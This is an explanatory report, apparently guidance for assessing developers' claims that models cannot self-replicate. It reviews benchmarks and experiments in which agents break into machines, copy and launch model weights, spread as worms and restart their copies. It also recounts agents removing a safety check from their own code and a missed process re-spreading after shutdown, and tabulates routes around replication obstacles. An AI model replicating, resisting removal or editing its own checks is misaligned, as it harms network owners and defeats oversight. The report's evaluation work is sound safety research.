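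The two studies conflict less than this suggests. In the successful experiment, the agent ran on an open-weight model and already had access to the target machine, so it could skip some of the steps that the models failed in RepliBench. The same model could therefore produce both results. Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that the review covers only models released up to mid-2025.

The institute does not seem to have published RepliBench results for any model tested after the third quarter of 2025. Claude models improved a lot within nine months in Air and colleagues' experiment, so a checker assessing a model from late 2026 should treat the published scores as out of date and ask for new ones.

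### Two other sets of tests

Kinniment and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center ran the first well-known tests of this kind in 2023. They built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks, which ranged from looking up a piece of text to fine-tuning a language model. A few tasks were directly relevant to replication. In one, the agent had to write a new language-model agent, and in another it had to make that agent restart whenever its machine did, as Pan and colleagues describe. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on harder ones.

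Despite these failures, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the tests were "not adequate to rule out" that near-future agents would be capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. They were concerned about models trained with a hundred times as much effective computing power, and they thought fine-tuning could make even the existing agents substantially more competent.

*Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of testing methods, reports that the team argued an agent would have to complete almost all of the 12 tasks to be capable of autonomous replication. Anthropic's first safety framework, from the same year, set its threshold at passing half of a list of tasks. Passing half the tasks gives an earlier warning, while passing almost all of them is better evidence that the agent has the ability. Neither rule accounts for which tasks the agent failed, although a single failure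 could matter more than ten passes.

SOCK, the 2025 benchmark by Raizada and colleagues, is smaller and more open. Its five tasks require an agent to copy its code within a folder, start new processes, keep one running in the background, schedule a relaunch and place a copy in a neighbouring virtual computer. A separate monitor records what happens. Raizada and colleagues published the tasks, software and logs, so anyone can repeat the tests, whereas the AI Security Institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private. SOCK doesn't test whether an agent can obtain money and computing power, because these steps were too complex to simulate. A model could pass all five tasks without being able to get a machine or a set of weights.

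Raizada and colleagues' scoring is a poor guide to whether a model is unable to self-replicate. Each task score combines success with speed, stealth, resource use and the quality of the agent's reasoning, and a failed attempt can earn partial credit. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last, because it was slow and exceeded its resource budget on two of them. A model that copies itself slowly has still replicated, so a checker should use the number of tasks passed and ignore the overall score.

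A geometric mean makes sense for plain success rates because, if every step is necessary, a rate near zero on one step should pull the overall score towards zero. An ordinary average doesn't do this.

### Why a failure can prove more than a pass

Black and colleagues designed RepliBench to support inability arguments, which conclude that a model cannot self-replicate because it fails at a necessary step. Passing every step separately does not show that a model can self-replicate, because it would still have to do the steps in order, carry information from one to the next, recover from its mistakes and avoid detection throughout. The AI Security Institute does not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate.

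In Air and colleagues' experiments, one open-weight model gained full control of the target machine in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, then handed the copying to a second agent. The second agent found the model's files in only about 40% of those successful break-ins. More runs failed at this handover than at any later point, and separate tests of hacking and of installing a model would not have included it.

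A failed step rules out replication only if the agent has no alternative to it, and a fault tree shows where alternatives exist. At some branches the agent needs everything below, such as both a model and a machine to run it on, while at others any one of several options is enough. Suppose an agent succeeds in renting a machine in 5% of attempts and in breaking into one in 44%, and the two are independent. If it tries both, it gets a machine 1 − 0.95 × 0.56 = 47% of the time, even though it fails to rent one 95% of the time.

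### Combining success rates

Guan and colleagues divided each of their worm's attacks into three stages, which makes their study a useful worked example. In a summary for a newsletter, Clark, in *Import AI 467*, gives success rates of about 80% for finding a machine's weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for setting up a new copy of the agent. He puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%, which is the product of the three:

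0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

Multiplying the rates is correct only if each was measured on attempts that had passed the stage before, so that the 53% covers attempts that had already found the weakness and the 88% covers attempts that had already exploited it. If the three rates came from separate tests on the same machines, the whole attack could succeed anywhere from 21% to 53% of the time. The low figure applies if no attempt would fail more than one stage, so that 20% + 47% + 12% = 79% of attempts fail. The high figure applies if every attempt that would fail the first or third stage would also fail the second, so that only 47% fail.

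Guan and colleagues report that the agent found the weakness in 82% of all attempts and gained administrator control in 44%, which is 54% of the attempts that found it. It then replicated to 88% of the machines it controlled. Clark's method is right because the rates are conditional, and the paper's figures give 0.44 × 0.88 = 39%.

Benchmarks such as RepliBench test each step separately, so their results give the checker only a range for how often a model would complete the whole process. If a model passed each of four necessary steps 80% of the time, multiplying the rates would give 41%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and failures between steps could lower it further. Failures often cluster, because some machines are harder to deal with at every stage. When they do, the whole process succeeds more often than the product suggests, so a developer who simply multiplies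 the rates may understate the risk.

The checker also has to find out what each percentage is a percentage of. Guan and colleagues list results for each target, and these add up to 337 successful exploitations in 996 attempts, which is 34%, not 44%. Much of the difference probably comes from weighting. The worm kept returning to machines it could not crack, so hard targets account for many of the attempts, but the researchers gave every target equal weight in some of their results. They may also have excluded some attempts, since they list a success rate of 87.5% for a target with 14 successes in 17 attempts, which is 82%. They also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but it exploited an average of 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified.

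The overall rate also depends on how much help the agent had. The 88% is the rate with purpose-built installation tools, which Guan and colleagues provided because the agent kept making errors when it installed its own software. Most of the copies also relied on a shared pool of processors for their model. In a separate test on machines that the agent already controlled, it launched a copy in 93.8% of 32 attempts, but a copy with its own working model in only 68.8%. Three overall rates are therefore defensible, though they measure slightly different things: the original 39%, about 30% using 68.8% for the last stage, and 23% using the 34% for exploitation as well.

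### What repeated attempts add

At 37% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.63^5, or about 90%.

In the worm study, however, the exploitation rate ranged from 2.3% on one machine to 100% on another. Suppose attempts succeed 70% of the time on half of all machines and 4% of the time on the other half, for an average of 37%. The chance that at least one of five attempts on the same machine succeeds is then 99.8% for an easy machine and 18% for a hard one. That averages 59%, rather than the 90% that applies if the agent picks a new machine at random for each attempt. Repeated attempts therefore weaken a developer's claim that no copy will appear anywhere much more than a claim about one well-protected server. In a week, the worm reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62%.

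A low success rate may not last as models improve. In two-thirds of the failed exploitations, the agent had identified the weakness and chosen a suitable technique but made errors in carrying it out. Guan and colleagues attribute these errors to their use of a small model from 2025, and expect better models to make fewer of them.

### Checking that the list of steps is complete

Several steps that look necessary for replication have turned out to be avoidable.

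| Step the model fails | A route that avoids it |
| --- | --- |
| Passing an identity check to rent a machine | Running on machines that the agent has broken into, as in the experiments by Guan and colleagues |
| Earning money for computing power | The same route, since stolen computing power is free |
| Copying a closed model's weights past the developer's security | Installing an open-weight model instead, as agents did in the experiments by Air and colleagues |
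| Starting a model on the new machine | Sending requests to a model that runs elsewhere, as most of the worm's copies did |

In April 2025 the AI Security Institute named three main obstacles to replication: identity checks, realistic defences around the weights, and setting up robust agents that persist. The table gives a way round the first two. Persistence is harder to avoid, but the evidence that models cannot manage it is getting old. In two of the worm's runs, an agent set its copy to restart automatically if stopped, although its instructions did not mention this. These runs are enough to show that a developer can no longer rely on the 2025 results for this step, though they are far from proving that a copy could survive a determined clean-up, because no one was defending the machines.

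An agent can sometimes skip a step because of its surroundings rather than its skill. In one run, Guan and colleagues accidentally left a file of administrator passwords among the worm's own files. The agent found the passwords and shared them with the other copies, which then spread quickly. When the researchers stopped the run by hand, they missed one process, which used the passwords it had kept to spread through the network again. They rightly excluded this run from their main results, because they were measuring the agent's ability to find and exploit weaknesses. But it may be the most informative run in the study for checking whether the list of steps is complete, since the passwords let the worm skip the stage where it most often failed.

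A rare shortcut can make replication much more likely than tests of the listed steps imply. Suppose a developer's component tests imply a 0.1% chance of replication by the expected route. If 5% of networks contain a stray password file, and an agent on such a network succeeds 60% of the time, the shortcut adds 3 percentage points. The developer's estimate would then be about 30 times too low, even if every test result was correct.

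To look for missing routes, the checker can start with successful replications already recorded in published experiments and the developer's incident reports. Each should include every step the developer calls necessary. If any run replicated without one of those steps, the checker should remove that step from the list of necessary ones.

People with computer security experience can then take each remaining step, assume that the model will never manage it, and look for another way to get a working copy. They should do this before they see the developer's list, which would steer them towards the same routes. If two teams work separately, the checker can estimate how many routes both have missed. For example, if one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10 and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. If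 only 4 were the same, the estimate would be 30, with 12 still missing. The checker should treat the estimate as a minimum, because teams tend to think of the same obvious routes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

The model can also help find routes to self-replication. The checker gives it the overall goal in an isolated network, without prescribing any steps, and reads the records for anything unexpected. Guan and colleagues saw several such surprises, including one in which a safety check wrongly stopped new copies from starting on some machines, and agents found the check in their own code and removed it. Barriers outside the machines the agents controlled still held, so anyone running such a test needs containment that the agent cannot edit.

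The checker can then list the steps of each known route in a table, with the model's result on each step. The inability argument holds only if the model fails at least one step in every route. When someone discovers a new route, the developer has to show that the model fails a step in that route too.

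## Testing the whole process from start to finish

An end-to-end test avoids the need to estimate how the success rates of separate steps combine. Since December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, Palisade Research, the University of Toronto and its partners, and Anthropic have published tests in which agents set up working copies of a model. For each test, a checker has to determine whether the agent did something that a developer had judged its model unable to do, or only completed an easier task.

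### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran the simplest test, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told agents running on two open-weight models to replicate themselves "on the local device", so each copy ran on the same computer as the original. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and its scaffold was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama never worked out what replication involved, and in another failed trial an agent shut down the process running its own model.

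Pan and colleagues first used two computers on a local network, and saw compressed versions of the models copy themselves from one to the other. They later moved to a single isolated machine for safety. They do not give a success rate for the two-computer runs.

The Fudan team's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 open-weight models in ten trials each. The agent now had to copy itself to a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves like its own computer, though it was on the same physical server. The agent had to log in to a service that allocated the container, transfer its files, install the software it needed and start both the model and the scaffold. Eleven models succeeded at least once. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B did best, each succeeding in seven trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on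 a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three.

The task was easier than replication outside a laboratory because the agent didn't have to find a machine, pay for one, break into one or hide. The instruction included the address of the login service and valid credentials. The agent's folder contained its weights and scripts for starting them, and the target had a suitable graphics processor. The agent still had to work out the procedure, and the researchers had left some necessary packages off the software list to see whether it would notice.

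Ten trials per model are also too few for precise success rates. Seven successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), so some of the 21 models with no successes may have been able to do the task. The study reports that success rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, but that is a difference between one success and seven in ten trials, and a 32-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. The tests show that several open-weight models could do the task, but they are a weak basis for ranking the models.

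### Whether the Fudan results contradict OpenAI and Google

Both Fudan papers contrast their findings with reports in which OpenAI and Google rated the self-replication risk of their own models as minimal. The Fudan team tested open-weight models instead, because a copied agent that still called GPT-o1 or Gemini would stop working if OpenAI or Google switched off the server. OpenAI could therefore be right about o1 even though Qwen can copy itself.

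There is still an indirect argument against the developers' judgements. The open-weight models that did the task ranked below o1 and Gemini on public leaderboards, so the stronger models could presumably do it too. The Fudan team suspects that the developers' tests failed to bring out the models' full ability, but could not confirm this because the developers had not published enough detail about their scaffolds. The team had also changed the scaffold, for example by making the agent plan three steps ahead.

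The developers' tasks were different too. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Google's tests included gaining access to its cloud platform, and OpenAI's included a Bitcoin wallet. Both companies asked the model to install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, rather than a copy of itself. A model could fail those tests and still copy itself if given a login and start-up scripts. The Fudan results are a good reason to repeat the developers' tests with a better scaffold, but they do not show that the developers' conclusions were wrong.

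A stronger model will not always succeed in an end-to-end test. In later experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, both newer than o1, produced no working copies, even excluding the runs they refused (leaving 47 for GPT-5 and 85 for GPT-5.1). GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of its 47 runs, so breaking in was not the main obstacle. Weaker models had succeeded in the Fudan tests, where the agents had start-up scripts and most of the models were smaller. The results therefore depend heavily on the test's set-up as well as on the model.

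### What rose from 6% to 81%

The Palisade study's most widely quoted result is a rise in success from 6% for Claude Opus 4 (2 of 36 runs) to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 (29 of 36), excluding refusals. Both models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had placed on the starting machine, rather than their own.

The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2–18% for Opus 4 and 65–90% for Opus 4.6. If refusals counted as failures, the success rate for Opus 4.6 would be 73%.

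Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got, which shows where the improvement came from. The percentages below exclude refusals.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (36 runs) | Opus 4.5 (37 runs) | Opus 4.6 (36 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights copied to the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Model started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

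The rise came entirely from later models getting better at copying the model and starting it. Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, so the targets were too easy to show any progress in hacking, and we can't infer from the 81% how often Opus 4.6 would succeed against a well-defended machine. Copying and starting a model is ordinary software installation, a skill that developers have commercial reasons to keep improving.

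OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B both scored 33%, each with a confidence interval of roughly 20–50%, but their tasks and setups differed. GPT-5.4 worked as a single agent and installed the 122-billion-parameter model, which needs two data-centre processors. Qwen3.6-27B used a second agent to copy its own, much smaller weights to a machine with one processor. Air and colleagues' statement that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4 is therefore true of the scores, but the scores do not establish that the models are equally able.

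The Qwen3.6-27B result is more direct evidence of self-replication than the closed-model results, because the model copied its own weights. The closed-model results contradict a narrower claim, that Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 cannot set up another model on a weakly protected machine. A developer could still claim that its model cannot steal its own weights, since the test did not involve those weights.

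### From one copy to a growing population

Making one copy is easier than continuing a chain of copies. Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B on three links of a chain. It succeeded in 19% of runs at the first link, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again without refusals. The researchers started each later link from a saved copy that already worked, so the later rates do not include earlier failures. With one attempt per link, the chance of completing all three would be about 0.1%. The targets also differed between links, so the falling success rates do not show that the copies became less capable.

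A population of copies can grow even at a low success rate if each copy can keep trying. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 16 attempts on average to produce a successor. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take as long, 16 attempts would take 8 to 16 hours, well within the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion. The copy would also need a supply of suitable machines, which the test provided.

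Refusals could also end a chain. At the third link, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. A test of ability excludes these runs, but a chain started by an unmodified model might often end because a copy refused to continue.

Guan and colleagues came closer to measuring growth. In 15 week-long runs, their worm averaged 5.1 generations and placed copies on an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and household or industrial devices. Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling every 1.6 days on average. To keep the number of copies steady at that growth rate, defenders would have to remove about 35% of them each day.

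This growth rate applies only to that small, undefended network. Growth was probably faster at first and slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so real defenders might have found it more easily than one designed for stealth.

The worm used published security advisories to exploit three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will be unable to exploit a flaw just because the flaw became public after training.

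Anthropic's test simulated cheaper hardware. According to Nolan, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself across and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai that CAISI had assessed in July, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that it reached seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not carry them out in sequence.

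According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 was spreading a model with 8 billion parameters rather than its own weights. If that small model had to direct the next stage by itself, the chain would probably have stalled, because models of that size failed the same test. A checker should ask Anthropic which model directed the agents on the later machines and where it was running. If every agent depended on GLM-5.2 running elsewhere, shutting down that service would have stopped the spread.

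The test would contradict a claim that GLM-5.2 cannot spread a working model across unprotected machines. Five trials are too few to establish how reliably it can do so, since four successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

### Whether the targets were too easy

Security experts have objected to the Palisade and Anthropic tests on similar grounds. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes one of them, O'Reilly, who pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades and that the Palisade researchers had planted the weaknesses. But he acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory.

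Air and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their target applications stored login details for the underlying machine, which real ones rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need extra steps. They reply that the types of weakness they used regularly appear in real software, and that other research shows models improving at harder attacks. They regard what happens after the break-in as their main contribution. The milestones support this reply, because most of the agents failed at copying and starting the model. However, the 81% is still not a reliable estimate of success against ordinary companies, where the break-in itself might fail.

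The result still matters, even though the comparison with older malware is correct, because these agents worked out their own attacks, while an ordinary worm carries a fixed set. An agent also has to install something far larger than a typical worm, which makes copying harder to do and easier to notice. *Self-Replicating Language Models* argues that current large models are big enough that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms could change this.

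Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that other experts worried more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about models acting on their own. Air and colleagues also consider deliberate use by people the easier case. This makes the test results more relevant to a developer of open-weight models, since a criminal can supply the intention that the model lacks.

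The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the Palisade team also published a simulator, which projects how agents would spread if they were as effective in the real world as in the tests. Whether they would be is disputed, so a checker should not treat the simulator's output as further evidence. The simulator cannot supply the missing measurements of how many machines are vulnerable and how quickly defenders respond.

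Gregory Kurtzer goes further in his criticism of Anthropic. Nolan quotes him as writing that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still "failed to demonstrate the headline".

His weakest complaint is that the agents were told to spread, because a test of ability has to tell the agent what to do. His complaint that the researchers' software launched the agents matters only if it also started the later copies, because then the agents did not complete every step themselves. The missing login is a real gap because it removed the step of gaining access. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the researchers call the results an upper bound for that reason. They also write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report,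 also states that the tests had some security steps removed.

Anthropic's wider argument combines several experiments that nobody has run as a single test. The researchers themselves split a model across the 15 television boxes to show that it can run on cheap hardware. To show that a small model can cope with unfamiliar devices, they had a 9-billion-parameter model set up another model on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. They tested spreading with a stronger model on simulated devices, and relied on existing hacking benchmarks for the break-in. Even if each result is sound, a single small model would still have to complete all of these steps in order.

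Even when compressed to four bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, the entire memory of one television box. A worm spreading between such boxes would therefore also have to split the model across several of them, as the researchers did by hand, or use a smaller model.

### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so the forecast implies that small models are only about six months behind it. Zhou and Freeman also make a separate, less certain prediction that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible "soon after".

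The forecast is about unfamiliar, low-powered devices, where getting a model to run is harder. On easier targets, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion limit, had already replicated. It broke into servers and copied itself in the Palisade tests in May. Those servers had data-centre processors, and each had a single known type of weakness.

The Palisade results are some evidence that small models are improving rapidly. Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size produced four in 31. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 9% of the time, so this is suggestive at best. The improvement at breaking in is much clearer, with the success rate rising from 36% to 81%.

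Copies may also improve without any change in their weights. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that a model copying its own weight file makes an exact copy and so cannot evolve. Notes partly overcome that limit, because later copies inherit what earlier ones learned. A test that starts every attempt afresh may therefore underestimate what a chain of copies can do.

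Slow speed is a stronger reason to doubt how dangerous such copies would be. The model on the 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that rate, an agent that had to write a hypothetical 50,000 tokens to set up its next copy would take about 36 hours. This fits the researchers' expectation that the population would take days to double.

Even a very large population of copies would have modest computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate for two million infected devices, the peak size of Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices. In groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies, which would together produce 80,000 tokens per second, roughly the output of 40 high-end data-centre chips. At the measured speed, the total would be nearer 52,000 tokens per second. Such a population could be very hard to remove even if it could do little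 work.

*Self-Replicating Language Models*, from November 2026, is the nearest later result, but it concerns a different kind of replication. A model had to write a program that trains a tiny new model, which then reproduces the program and can repeat the process. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that the researcher ran locally succeeded, but these were compressed, and some got only one attempt.

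These results do not show whether Anthropic's forecast is correct. The task tests whether a model can write a short training program, and the offspring have about a million parameters and can only reproduce. As of early December, no published test appears to have shown a small model matching GLM-5.2 on the eight simulated devices. To find out whether the forecast is correct, someone would have to run Anthropic's test on the best small models available at the end of the year, with enough trials to estimate a success rate.

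### What the tests left out

No test was the most realistic in every respect. Guan and colleagues' worm had to find its own targets, but it had purpose-built installation tools. Air and colleagues' agents had to install a full model with general-purpose software, but they knew the target's address. GLM-5.2 had to find machines and set up a model on them, but it did not have to break in. A test that combined the hardest part of each would be much more demanding, and its success rate would probably be lower than in any of these tests.

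None of the agents had to earn money. RepliBench tests some of the steps for obtaining resources, but separately from the rest. The worm didn't need money because it ran on stolen computing power.

The largest gap in these tests is whether copies would survive. Pan and colleagues did show a copy that kept running after the original was shut down, but they had added code that told the agent to replicate when someone tried to stop it, and nobody then tried to remove the copy. So these tests neither support nor contradict a developer's argument that defenders would remove copies faster than they spread.

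| Test | Own weights | Defended targets | Self-funding | Survival against removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Yes | No. The copy ran on the same computer | Not tested | One copy outlived the original, but nobody hunted for it |
| *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, March 2025 | Yes | No. The agent received a valid login | Not tested | No test of copies against people removing them |
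| Air and colleagues, open-weight models, May 2026 | Yes | No. One easy weakness and no defensive layers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Air and colleagues, closed models, May 2026 | No. They installed Qwen's weights | No. The same kind of target | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | Yes on some machines, while most copies used a shared model | No. The machines had planted weaknesses and no defenders | Not tested, but the worm used stolen computing power | Not tested |
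| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | No. GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model | No. The machines required no login | Not tested | Not tested |

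## Deciding what a failed test proves

In the Palisade experiments, GPT-5 produced no working copies in the 47 runs that it did not refuse. A model that is able to replicate could still get a result like that because of bad luck, a faulty test, too small a budget or a reluctance to try. If a developer cites such a result as evidence that its model cannot self-replicate, a checker has to deal with each of these explanations before accepting the inability argument.

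### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a model fails all of n independent trials. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is the rate at which so many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Attempts that give an even chance of success at that rate |
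| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 2 or 3 |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 7 |
| 100 | 3% | About 23 |
| 300 | 1% | About 69 |

The Fudan team gave each model ten trials, so the 21 models with no successes could each have a true success rate of up to 26%. The limit is 6.2% for GPT-5 and 3.5% for GPT-5.1, which failed 85 times.

Even a 1% success rate matters if an agent can keep trying. The chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. One patient user could make 300 attempts, or 300 users could make one each. If an agent will get m attempts after failing all n trials, the upper limit on its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.05^(m/n), which is 95% when m equals n. Getting the limit down to 5% takes about 58 failed trials for every attempt the agent will get, or roughly 5,800 trials for an agent that can try 100 times. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark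 binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) similarly points out that if a model never solves some of the problems in a benchmark, the upper limit on what it could solve in many more attempts stays close to 100%.

Few testers can run thousands of trials, so a developer should say how many attempts its argument allows for. It should also report results for each task. If 300 failures are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task had only 15 trials, so the upper limit on its success rate is 18%, compared with 1% if all 300 had been on the same task.

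The usual way of calculating error bars doesn't work when a model fails every trial. It multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so it gives a result of 0% with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals perform well on small pass/fail samples. The choice of method changes the range noticeably. For Anthropic's four successes in five trials, the range of 28% to 99% comes from the more cautious Clopper-Pearson method, while Wilson's gives 38% to 96%. The checker should get the raw counts and redo the calculation.

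All these limits assume the trials are independent. If the same missing software package stops every run, 300 failures are no more informative than one.

### Failures unrelated to ability

The checker therefore needs to know why each run failed. In its guidelines on elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's best performance), METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with ability and would go away with a bug fix, a better scaffold or a little training. Refusals are the obvious example, but other spurious failures are easier to miss. An agent may wrongly say it has no internet access, do half the task and suggest that somebody else finish it, or not receive the end of its instructions because the scaffold cut them off.

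When a failure is spurious, METR recommends that evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the error and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. A failure with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, can count as real only after the evaluators have tried to overcome such problems on a separate set of practice tasks. METR describes these rules as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

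Spurious failures also weaken the statistics. Suppose a model fails all 60 runs, which gives an upper limit of 4.9% on its success rate. If the transcripts show that 18 of those runs were refusals and 12 timed out, only 30 are left and the limit rises to 9.5%. Even that may be too low, since the runs that timed out could be the ones that had got furthest.

Somebody has to read the transcripts to find out why a model failed. When UK, EU and Australian government bodies tested two open models on hacking tasks, they checked whether the agent had complied with the task, given up on it as impossible or failed to call its tools correctly (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

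Even carefully made tests often contain faults. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that had gone through human review and attempts to break it before release. They found defects in 28 tasks. In more than half of these, the instructions didn't match the grading, so a correct solution could fail. In 12, a software package, web page or something else outside the benchmark had changed since its release. Repairing the tasks changed some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points and raised the pass rates of five tasks from 15% or less to over 50%.

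A replication test can have the same faults because the agent has to download software, start a large model and satisfy an automatic check that the copy works. The checker should run a known working solution in the same environment before and after the trials. If that solution fails, the model's failures are not evidence that it cannot self-replicate. Buchanan and colleagues set time and memory limits to at least 1.5 times what the known solution needs, so that a correct attempt does not fail by slightly exceeding them.

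### How much more effort changes the result

Better scaffolds can raise scores a great deal. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a minimal scaffold, although the gap has since shown signs of closing. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by the same amount as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute.

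A tight time limit can make an agent fail a task it is able to do. Over half of all failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench ended because time ran out. Some of the apparent difference between scaffolds is also a difference in speed. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one scaffold than with another, but most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long.

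An agent may also fail a test because it was allowed too few tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, so 300 runs would cost about $3,000. A full replication test would cost more per run, but cost is still a weak reason for a developer releasing a frontier model to keep the limit low.

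A bigger budget helps much more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget far above the usual level added about 12 percentage points in advanced mathematics and on a set of expert-level questions, but less than one point on a medical benchmark. On hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent trying to replicate can do this by sending its copy a request and seeing whether it answers.

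The checker should therefore ask for success rates at several token budgets. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when using ten times as many tokens would raise the success rate by less than one percentage point.

A success rate that stays at zero as the token budget grows is harder to interpret. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen only failures and might have concluded that a larger budget would not help. Recording how many of the attack's 32 steps each run completed shows progress that the final result misses. The Palisade team's replication test recorded progress in the same way.

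### What the developer should document

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating a model. A checker needs a detailed record to judge whether they did.

| The record should contain | What the checker can find out from it |
| --- | --- |
| The model version and settings, and whether it still refuses | Whether the test used the most capable version |
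| Each scaffold tried, and how the developer chose between them | Whether a better one was available |
| Limits on tokens, turns, time and money, with results at several budgets | Whether the model ran out of room |
| The number of runs per task, and the rule for excluding or repeating any | The upper limit on the success rate, and any selective counting |
| A known solution that passes in the same environment | Whether success was possible |
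| The cause of every failed run | How many failures were spurious |
| Changes that did not improve the score | How hard the developer tried |

METR also proposes that the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Such a declaration is easy to make, so METR suggests having another team try to beat the score too. This is probably the best check on elicitation, because it does not depend on the developer's account of its own effort. When there is no time for that, evaluators can look for METR's warning signs, such as a low success rate on tasks that should be easy, or a score that falls after researchers exclude or repeat runs, since removing spurious failures should not lower a model's score.

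### Models that hold back

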